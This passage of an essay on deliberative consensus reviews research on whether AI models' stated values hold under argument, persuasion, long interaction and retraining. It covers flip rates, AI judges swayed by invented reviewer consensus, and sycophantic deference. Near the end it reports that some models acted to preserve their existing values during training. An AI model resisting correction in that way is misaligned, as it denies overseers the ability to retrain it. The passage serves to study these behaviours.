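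Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023), in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, simulated a variation on this model. Each listener moves part of the way towards a speaker's rating of a candidate if their two ratings are close enough, and gives at least as much weight to speakers from her own group as to others. A majority of 80 voters and a minority of 20 chose five winners from 50 candidates. Deliberation usually raised voters' total satisfaction and the number who approved of at least one winner, and it helped more when it exposed voters to a wider range of views. This is a reason to mix people from the estate with people from the pool's side of town. But the voters were simulated, and Mehra and colleagues assumed they would respond to one another in this way.

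### Agreement that survives new arguments

None of these models includes arguments, so the panel would settle on £27.50 even if a receipt in the next room showed that the taxi costs £45. A more demanding standard requires "the household needs at least £25" to belong to every member's deliberated judgment, meaning that each member has an argument for it that she would never see defeated. Averaging can't guarantee this. A panel could also meet the standard before its members had agreed on anything, if they hadn't yet heard the arguments. It could later stop meeting the standard if a new member joined, because she might reject an argument that was decisive for everyone else.

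John Rawls asked what could hold a society together when its members will never share a religion or a philosophy. One possibility is a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it can't win. Rawls's example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and either might have dropped toleration once it was strong enough. In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, each side supports the same principles for reasons that come from its own outlook, so its support continues when the balance of power shifts. He was thinking of the basic principles of a constitution, but the contrast applies to councils too. If the pool's supporters vote for the hospital bus only in exchange for votes next year, the deal may not survive an election. Support for the bus is more likely to last if one councillor backs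 it out of a religious duty to the sick and another because she thinks equal citizens should have equal access to care.

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, set a stricter ideal, in which people who have deliberated well agree about what to do if and only if they agree about the reasons. They ask only for meta-consensus rather than unanimity, meaning that people accept one another's values as legitimate and one another's disputed beliefs as credible. In their view, agreement without shared reasons can work but is easily upset when the issue changes or people describe it differently.

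Shared reasons may not make an agreement last longer. If every councillor supports the bus for the same reason, one good argument against that reason could change all their minds, whereas it might change only one mind if their reasons differ. But councillors with different reasons may disagree on the next question. For example, replacing the bus with an ambulance car may satisfy the councillor who cares about duty to the sick but not the one who cares about equal access.

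Niemeyer and Dryzek studied a citizens' jury in which 12 people spent four days considering the Bloomfield Track, a rough road in the tropical north-east of Australia. The options ranged from surfacing the road to closing it. Two jurors ranked closure first before the deliberation, and seven did afterwards. Their basic values hardly changed. Before and after, the jurors accepted that the environment mattered and that isolated communities had a fair claim to access. But they stopped believing that erosion from the road was ruining coral reefs, and they no longer thought the road was important for access, because there was another route inland. If Wiggins is right about needs, we would expect people to keep agreeing on a need while changing their minds about what meets it, as these jurors did. But the study covered only one jury and compared views just before and just after the discussion,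 so it can't show whether the agreement lasted.

Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, ask how far agreement can fall when people add new arguments. They measure agreement on a topic, which is a set of arguments that each member may accept or leave out. A member's satisfaction with a joint conclusion is the share of these arguments on which it matches the member's own conclusion. The degree of minimal agreement is the highest satisfaction that a single joint conclusion can guarantee every member. In their example, three managers consider three initiatives. One wants all of them, another wants two and the third wants none, so no joint conclusion gives the least satisfied manager more than 1/3.

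They prove that agreement stays complete if every member accepts the whole topic, no new argument attacks what they accept, and each member gives up accepted arguments only when something new attacks them. If members share only part of the topic, agreement can fall, but the shared part limits how far. Suppose two councillors accept the same two of four arguments and keep them. At worst, they come to disagree about the other two, and the council can then adopt a compromise that matches each councillor on three of the four, so agreement can't fall below 0.75.

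Kampik and Nieves also state a general minimum for how far each member agrees with the group's conclusion when members share nothing: half the arguments in the topic, rounded down. This works for two members but seems to fail for four. Suppose the topic has two arguments. One member accepts neither, another accepts both, the third accepts only the first, and the fourth accepts only the second. Whatever the group concludes, one member will disagree with it on both arguments.

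A larger problem is that the guarantees cover only arguments that don't attack the agreed conclusions, and the arguments that endanger a consensus usually do. In an example from Kampik and Nieves, three members with different standards of reasoning all accept three arguments. Someone then raises two self-contradictory objections. The most cautious member abandons all three arguments, the least cautious keeps them all, and minimal agreement falls from 1 to 1/3.

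The members can prevent this by committing in advance to a stricter rule, under which they give up a conclusion only for an objection they can't reject. This would have kept the agreement complete. But the rule can preserve mistakes. Suppose two auditors contradict each other's figures, but the council can't afford the bus whichever auditor is right. Neither auditor can refute the other, so under the rule the councillors would go on planning to fund it.

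The theorems assume that the same people, with the same standards, consider the larger set of arguments, so they don't cover new members. In simulations with three members and randomly generated arguments, the median member's agreement was the most stable and minimal agreement the least. Agreement also became less stable when the topic itself grew, so an agreement about one household's taxi money would be more stable than one that keeps taking in new questions about welfare.

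### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

A council can make a stable decision without agreeing on the answer. Suppose it could pay for the pool, a minibus or the full bus route, and a third of the councillors hold each of these rankings:

- pool, minibus, bus
- minibus, bus, pool
- bus, pool, minibus

Two-thirds prefer the pool to the minibus, two-thirds prefer the minibus to the bus, and two-thirds prefer the bus to the pool. This is Condorcet's paradox: a majority would prefer another option whatever the council chooses, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

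The options can be lined up by how much transport they provide, from pool to minibus to bus. The first two rankings are single-peaked along this line, meaning that the councillors who hold them like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The last ranking is not single-peaked, because it puts the middle option at the bottom. If the councillors who hold it come to see the dispute as one about transport and switch to bus, minibus, pool, the minibus beats each of the other options by two-thirds to one-third. The councillors then agree only that the dispute is about transport, and are still evenly split over the best option.

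List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect. They used nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers questions and receives balanced briefing papers. Participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the same questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven. One of the Texas polls asked people to rank goals that included meeting everyone's basic electricity needs. For each issue, List and colleagues found the ordering of the options on which the largest share of people's rankings were single-peaked, and recorded that share.

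That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention, and it didn't rise overall on the three that people had already debated a lot. People were therefore becoming clearer about what divided them, but agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

Participants may just have been copying the rankings of politicians they liked. To look for signs of learning, List and colleagues split each sample by how many factual questions people answered correctly at the end. On the issues where they could do this, the share of single-peaked rankings rose by about 15 points in the better-informed half and by 5 in the other. On the three high-profile issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the rest, which explains the lack of an overall gain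 on those issues. These results favour learning over copying as the explanation, but not conclusively, because the people who know the most at the end of a weekend may differ from the others in many other ways.

Critics accept that single-peaked rankings prevent cycles but doubt that a shared dimension is enough to make rankings single-peaked. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, report two objections by Jonathan Aldred. The first is that some ways of describing options, such as by hair colour, don't put them in any order. The second is that someone may accept an order but like both ends of it, such as a person who likes very short and very long hair but nothing in between.

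Ottonelli and Porello add their own objection, which bears directly on needs. People defend their choices in public by citing merits, so nobody argues for a project because it is the least productive. If everyone accepts productivity as the only standard and agrees on the facts, they will rank the projects the same way and so agree on the answer as well as the dimension. To keep disagreeing along a single dimension, they need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness. They must also agree on what results each project would have, and that one project is less fair than another exactly when it is more productive. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that these conditions are demanding and leave little room for pluralism.

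"Need" is a word of this kind. If the councillors all accept that the neediest come first and agree on who would suffer harm, they will agree on the bus. If some of them weigh need against popularity, the projects will form a single line only if those that meet more need are also less popular. A minibus that residents both need and like would break the pattern. The objection is convincing about what complete agreement on a dimension would require. It weakens the poll results less, because List and colleagues counted how many rankings fitted a line, whatever people's reasons for them, and found more after discussion. They also acknowledged that rankings can become single-peaked without people agreeing on what the line means.

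In the Australian citizens' jury, by contrast, the number of jurors with single-peaked rankings on the ordering by level of access rose only from nine to ten out of 12, though closing the road had gained five first choices. Niemeyer and Dryzek found that the jurors had narrowed the dispute to a choice between closing the road and keeping it in some form. A group can evidently come to see a question in the same way without placing all the options along a single scale.

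### What a lasting consensus would take

Each of these lines of work supports a condition under which consensus is more likely to last, but most of the tests measure whether a group reaches agreement, not how long the agreement lasts.

| Condition | Support | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions can reach everyone, and members are not strongly attached to their first views or deaf to distant ones | DeGroot's theorem and the models that followed | Friedkin and Johnsen compared their model with short discussions in small groups; Mehra and colleagues used simulations |
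| Members agree on a minimum standard, not just on the name of a need | Braybrooke's and Fraser's arguments | student groups agreed on an income floor within one session |
| Members see the dispute along the same dimension | Black's theorem that single-peaked rankings rule out majority cycles | List and colleagues compared answers before and after a weekend |
| Members have reasons for the agreement that don't depend on who is in power | Rawls's argument | the jury of 12 linked reasons and choices more consistently after discussion, but faced no change of power |
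| Members give up a conclusion only when a new argument attacks it | theorems by Kampik and Nieves | randomly generated arguments |

Researchers could test whether a consensus lasts by returning after a year to councils that had agreed on a minimum standard of hospital transport. They would replace a few members at random in some councils, present others with a strong new argument, and leave the rest alone. Asking members privately would show whether they still accepted the standard or only went along with it. The researchers would also need to ask each member for her reasons at the start, to find out whether agreements based on shared reasons outlast those based on different ones, as Niemeyer and Dryzek expect.

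## Whether the values of AI systems hold under argument and pressure

A council could also ask an AI assistant which project to fund. Suppose the assistant is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce replies. The assistant recommends the pool, then switches to the bus after a supporter of the bus types that patients would be stranded without it. As with the councillor, the switch alone doesn't show what changed. But unlike with the councillor, researchers can start a fresh copy of the model that has never received the argument, or give another copy the same arguments in a different order.

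After the exchange, four things could be different:

- the assistant's answer to the question it has just discussed;
- its stance for the rest of the conversation, if it still recommends the bus after twenty messages about something else;
- its behaviour in a task, if it moves money to the bus when it later drafts the budget;
- its weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how the model responds to any text.

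A conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Unless the system keeps notes from earlier conversations, or its developer trains it further, the next person who asks will use the same model and will probably get the answer "pool".

Researchers measure a model's flip rate, the share of test questions on which it changes its answer after an intervention. A model that changes 30 of 200 answers has a flip rate of 0.15. Value drift is a change over a long interaction in the values a model expresses. A model can have a high flip rate and little drift if it changes its answer whenever someone objects but soon returns to its usual answers.

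### How often answers change

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, put them through ten rounds of argument with another model, and asked the question again. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised a safety concern, and the model answered by choosing between two opposing statements. The two models debated freely in some runs, while in others one tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. The researchers also recorded which action or software tool the model picked when each choice implied a position.

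| Model | Answers changed after debate | Answers changed after persuasion with facts | Actions changed after debate | Actions changed after persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

The persuader's technique mattered less than which model was being persuaded. GPT-5 changed 61 to 73 per cent of its answers, depending on the technique, and GPT-OSS-120B changed 23 to 24 per cent.

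A model may give different answers to the same question, because models usually generate their replies partly at random. The figures in the table count every difference between the earlier and later answers, so they include this noise. If a model would recommend the pool 70 per cent of the time, two separate recommendations will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, even if nobody has argued with it. With two options, this noise can't make the answers differ more than half the time on average. GPT-5's 72.7 per cent therefore shows a real shift, but the smaller figures are weaker evidence on their own. The researchers also picked safety requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, and answers to such requests may be unusually easy to change.

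Developers use language models to judge the output of other models, for example to decide whether a reply is safe. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured separately how noise and pressure affect such verdicts. Nine models judged borderline items from six datasets. When the researchers repeated a question, added irrelevant characters or swapped the order of two arguments, the models changed 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns. In some runs the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, and in others they gave scores from 1 to 5. A score counted as changed only if it moved by two or more points.

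| Pressure on the judge | Yes-or-no verdicts changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Scores changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counter-argument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A claim of expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| An invented consensus of reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
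| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

(The study also gives a higher range for the adaptive persuader, 62 to 91 per cent depending on the task, which evidently counts changes in another way.)

An invented consensus of three dissenting reviewers changed more verdicts than a counter-argument did. A Bayesian judge that trusted the claim could reasonably take it into account, since the reviewers' disagreement would be evidence of a mistake. But repeating the same mild doubt over ten turns nearly doubled the share of yes-or-no verdicts that changed, even though repetition adds no evidence.

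Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of pressure, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 kept 81 per cent of its verdicts, while GPT-5 kept 42 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts, 2 per cent, when the researchers only repeated or reworded the question, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pressure. A developer who tests an AI judge only by repeating questions could therefore badly overestimate how often it will keep its verdict when someone objects.

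Five of the datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could classify changes as corrective if they moved towards the correct answer and corrupting if they moved away from it. Between 56 and 63 per cent of changes were corrupting under the scripted kinds of pressure, compared with 70 per cent under the adaptive persuader. These changes make the judges less accurate, but they don't show that pressure draws judges towards mistakes, because the challenges always opposed the original verdict. Suppose a judge is right about 60 items out of 100 and gives way on half of them, whether or not it was right. It will corrupt 30 verdicts and correct 20, so 60 per cent of its changes will be corrupting. A judge that weighed the arguments well would give way more often when it was wrong. Corrective changes significantly outnumbered corrupting ones in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale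 and type of pressure.

The judges looked less steady on the borderline items than they would on ordinary ones. On an unselected sample from one safety dataset, the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader did just as well. The best predictor of instability was disagreement among the nine models before anyone challenged them. Some of the changes may therefore be more like the councillor filling a gap in her preferences than giving up a settled view. Many of the verdicts also had little to do with values. The least stable task was deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text, and a model can change that verdict without changing its values.

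Models can also shift when nobody is arguing with them. Geng and colleagues had six models read long texts by conservative or progressive authors, up to 80,000 words, and compared their answers to 51 political questions before and after. Grok 4 changed 27 per cent of its answers and GPT-5 about 14 per cent, and the models generally moved towards the author's side. In a follow-up with two of the models, hiding the sentences closest in meaning to a question had no consistent effect. This should have reduced the shift if the models had changed their answers because of relevant facts in the texts, so a text's general outlook may matter more than its facts. But selecting sentences this way could have missed some relevant facts, because a sentence can be evidence about gun control without mentioning guns.

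### Whether a changed answer carries over into action

A model may change what it says without changing how it acts. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed more of its answers than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. In conversations of up to ten rounds, most changes in these two models' answers came early, while changes in their actions kept increasing. An analyst who only asked the council's assistant for its opinion could therefore miss a change in how it drafted the budget.

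Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a new stance after the subject changes. They asked a model for its view on a disputed claim, gave it an argument for the opposite view, and asked again immediately and after eight unrelated questions and answers. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, 69 per cent of stances changed and stayed changed after an appeal to authority, but so did 52 per cent in the control runs, which used no persuasive tactic. The small Llama 3.1 model kept a changed stance in 87 per cent of the control runs but in only 66 to 81 per cent of the runs with a persuasive tactic. Without control runs, researchers would have attributed most of these changes to the arguments.

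They then gave each agent an unrelated task, such as researching how to quit smoking or writing a program. Before the task, some agents received a persuasive message about a political topic and others received a neutral message. Both groups had to commit to a position. A third group received neither message.

| Average | No added message | Neutral message | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
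| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time on coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues compare the last two columns and report that persuasion increased research time by 56 per cent, an effect they call persuasion propagation. But the persuaded agents behaved much like those that had received no message, and it was the agents given the neutral message that behaved unusually. Agents that resisted the argument also changed their web research about as much as those that accepted it, and the most easily persuaded agents did not reliably change their behaviour the most. The experiment shows that earlier conversation can affect a later task, but it gives little reason to think that the new stance caused the change.

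A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that a stated belief can affect unrelated work. Instead of persuading the agent, the researchers told it just before the task that it believed or disbelieved the claim. Agents averaged 3.2 searches when told they believed the claim, 4.4 when told they disbelieved it, and 4.3 when given a neutral statement. Nobody knows why being told they believed this claim made agents search less.

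### Drift over long interactions

The values of an assistant that talks with residents every day might drift even if no single conversation changes them much. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, simulated a society of about 1,200 agents with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B. They gave each agent a persona based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, with a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Each agent had about six conversations, on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and kept a summary of each conversation for later use.

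On the stricter of two standards, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's personas, 3.9 per cent of Gemini's and 6.4 per cent of Gemma's changed their expressed values. But fewer than half of each model's personas (44, 45 and 32 per cent respectively) had expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations. A model that keeps expressing its usual values instead of the assigned ones will also show little drift, so the low rates are weak evidence that models can maintain an assigned value.

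The measure also understates drift because it compares an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Each agent had about six conversations, so the starting point makes up about a third of the later measurement. Atif and colleagues found larger changes across the population. At the start, 19.8 per cent of personas had moderate positions on both scales. By the end, another model that read the conversations judged only 13.0 per cent of GPT-4o's personas, 7.7 per cent of Gemini's and 6.6 per cent of Gemma's to be moderate on both. Removing details such as age and religion raised the share of GPT-4o's personas that expressed their assigned values from 44 to 71 per cent, though the researchers tried this on only 82 personas. Stereotypes attached to those details may have competed with the assigned values.

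A user and a developer may also pull a model in opposite directions. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user who pressed for one value over ten turns, and steered the assistant towards the same value or its opposite. Some conversations pitted self-direction against security, and others universalism (concern for all people and nature) against power. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers tracked the assistants' values with a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's internal activity which values the conversation expresses.

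Without any pressure, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and the developer's steering pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, meaning only that the average score stayed on the original side of zero. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which side prevails. But the same result could occur without the model resisting either push. If a model starts with a leaning of +0.5, and the user and the developer push it by −1 and +1, the pushes cancel and leave +0.5.

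The averages also hid how much the effects faded during a conversation. When the researchers instructed Qwen to favour self-direction against a user who favoured security, its score was 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. Testing only the first reply would have made the instruction look successful. Altering the model's internal activity directly often maintained the new value for longer, but in some directions the text became repetitive loops, and in one set of Qwen's conversations coherence fell from about 84 to 22 out of 100. These results depend heavily on the probe, which the researchers did not check against human judgments of the conversations.

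### Changing a view or following the user

An assistant that switches to the bus might be following the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and according to earlier research cited in *Jagged Judges*, these ratings reward models that give way. If the assistant always tends to recommend what the user seems to want, it learns something about the user from the objection to the pool and changes its recommendation, while the tendency itself stays the same. The person with the lottery tickets came to prefer the left one in the same way. On this reading, a model that changes most of its answers under argument could still have very stable fundamental preferences, but they would be preferences for agreement, and its answers about buses and pools would derive from them.

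This would make the belief-only view fit the results better than the flip rates suggest. It can't explain all the results, because no user was pressing the models that read political books. It also stretches the word "preference", which has meant a state of mind throughout. *Jagged Judges* takes no position on whether models literally have beliefs, and the experiments can't settle the question.

Role-play is another possible explanation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as a government plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. A model asked to argue as a security official favoured safety, and one asked to argue as a civil-rights activist favoured privacy. The study covered ten values, and in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value,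 the model expressed the value most strongly when asked to take its side, less strongly when asked neutrally and least when asked to take the other side. Lawyers can argue an assigned side without changing their values, and a model could likewise play the part of someone who had been persuaded without changing its own.

Dietrich and List's account fits these results well. A role or a speech could change which features of the options count without changing how the model weighs them. That would also explain why a fresh copy given neither the role nor the speech gives the usual answer. But the answer format makes this hard to test. In *Jagged Judges*, mild doubt changed 14 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn but only 0.5 per cent of scores on the five-point scale. When yes-or-no verdicts changed, they more often moved towards the stricter answer, such as "unsafe", while scores more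 often moved towards the lenient one. The same judge might therefore seem to become stricter or more lenient under pressure, depending on the answer format.

Researchers can separate some of these explanations by testing copies of the council's assistant. After one user has argued for the bus, a second user who has expressed no opinion could join the conversation and ask for a recommendation. If the assistant goes back to recommending the pool, it was probably deferring to the first user. Another copy could receive ten messages that object to the pool without giving a reason, and a third could receive equally long arguments for each project in turn. An assistant that weighs arguments should respond to the reasons and not to the number of objections. To test whether the assistant acts on what it says, the researchers could ask each copy to allocate a real budget and compare the result with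 what it had said.

### Whether something fixed lies beneath the answers

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that models have increasingly coherent values. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models fitted a single utility function better than those of smaller ones. If that function describes lasting values, a model might change its answer under pressure without changing its values.

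Critics object that a model that must pick one of two outcomes can't report that it is indifferent or has no ranking. The method therefore supplies some of the completeness that a utility function needs. Choices can also be coherent without being stable, as the experiments on arbitrary prices suggested. To show that a model's utilities are stable, researchers would have to change the wording or present an argument, then fit the utilities again and find roughly the same numbers.

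Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that a model's priorities depend on how researchers ask about them. They compared a standard questionnaire, which asks how much the model resembles someone who holds a certain value, with concrete dilemmas. All ten models gave tradition and benevolence (care for people close to oneself) higher priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire. Nine gave conformity lower priority, and eight did the same for universalism. The researchers describe this as a move from ideals to practical priorities. A questionnaire profile may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will recommend in a specific case. The gap doesn't show that models lack values, since people may also answer the two kinds of question differently.

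Another approach treats a model's values as a distribution of answers, with a typical position and a spread around it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. On this view, if a model recommends the pool 70 per cent of the time, its values have changed only when that percentage changes, so a single recommendation of the bus is no evidence of change.

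To compare groups, they used a distance that counts both parts. For a single value with bell-shaped distributions, it is

distance² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is a group's average position and σ its spread. About 92 per cent of the squared distance between models and human groups came from the difference in averages. Most models were further from even the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 models that the researchers examined more closely, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. They describe models as having "crystallized" around a narrow and idealised set of values.

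This is good evidence that models have typical positions, but weaker evidence that those positions resist argument, because averaging over many queries will produce a centre whether or not a persuader could move it. To show that answers vary around a stable centre, the researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji belonged to a tweet. The models often repeated the same wrong emoji, but that may have little to do with values. The researchers also report that a prompt alone can shift a model on some values, while shifting it on others takes further training.

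The study of value conflicts proposes that models' values have "bounded plasticity", somewhere between a fixed core and complete flexibility. In dilemmas with high stakes, little time and a forced choice, the models gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals. Some values were harder to shift than others when the question described them in negative terms, and the researchers suggest that models may have a "bottom line". The resistance might also come from training that discourages models from disparaging certain values, in which case the models would be following a rule about what to say. The study tested the newest models of any described here, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did not put them through long arguments. None of the studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026.

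### What the order of training leaves behind

If a model has lasting dispositions, they are in its weights, which a developer can change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined how the order of training affects the result. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained three small open models on answers from the two groups, mixed in eleven proportions from 0 to 100 per cent.

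When the models answered directly, their leanings were more lopsided than the mixture of examples they had learned from. Reasoning first reduced this effect. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, a roughly balanced set of examples was enough to remove a leaning. This was harder with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and a model with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing side. Some training sequences that included a reward-based method could not restore balance with any mixture.

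Liu and colleagues then tested how stable the leanings were, with a stricter flip rate than the general one:

flip rate = (questions where the answer moves from the model's own side to the opposing side) / (questions where it first gave its own side's answer).

If a model gives its own side's answer to 160 questions and then switches to the opposing side's answer on 24 of them, its flip rate is 24/160 = 0.15. Switching to a third answer doesn't count as a flip. The table shows results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B that leaned Democratic after two stages of training.

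| Leaning after the first stage | A source endorses the opposing answer | An instruction to give the opposing answer | Partly undoing the last stage of training | Further training on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

These versions leaned the same way at the end, but they weren't equally stable. Prompts most easily changed the models that had started neutral. They hardly affected the models that had started Republican, which changed the most when the researchers altered their weights. The 0.59 from undoing the last stage is unsurprising, because doing so removes some of the training that had reversed the leaning. Further training is a fairer test, and its effect was only moderately larger on the reversed models here. After three stages, however, the flip rate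 was 0.83 for models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 0.28 for those that had leaned Democratic at both points.

The results support the view that Strohmaier and Messerli's distinction between strength and commitment also applies to models, since a model's current answers didn't reveal how stable they were. They also suggest an answer to the worry that commitment only restates that a preference lasted, because a developer knows a model's training history before anyone tests whether its preferences last. But the detailed results cover one small model and one political division, and none of the interventions was an argument. An instruction to choose the opposing answer tests obedience, and a model that ignores the instruction could still be persuaded by a good reason.

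In some experiments, models have also acted to keep their existing values during training. The theory of goal preservation predicts this for agents that foresee a change to their values and judge it by their current goals.

Values can also pass from one model to another without being discussed. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers. Liu and colleagues did this with answers to school mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and puzzles about the meaning of sentences, none of which asked for opinions. The small models still picked up some of the larger model's leaning on the survey questions. If the council replaced its assistant with a cheaper one trained on the old one's answers, the new assistant might favour the same kinds of project, even if its training data included nothing about pools or buses.
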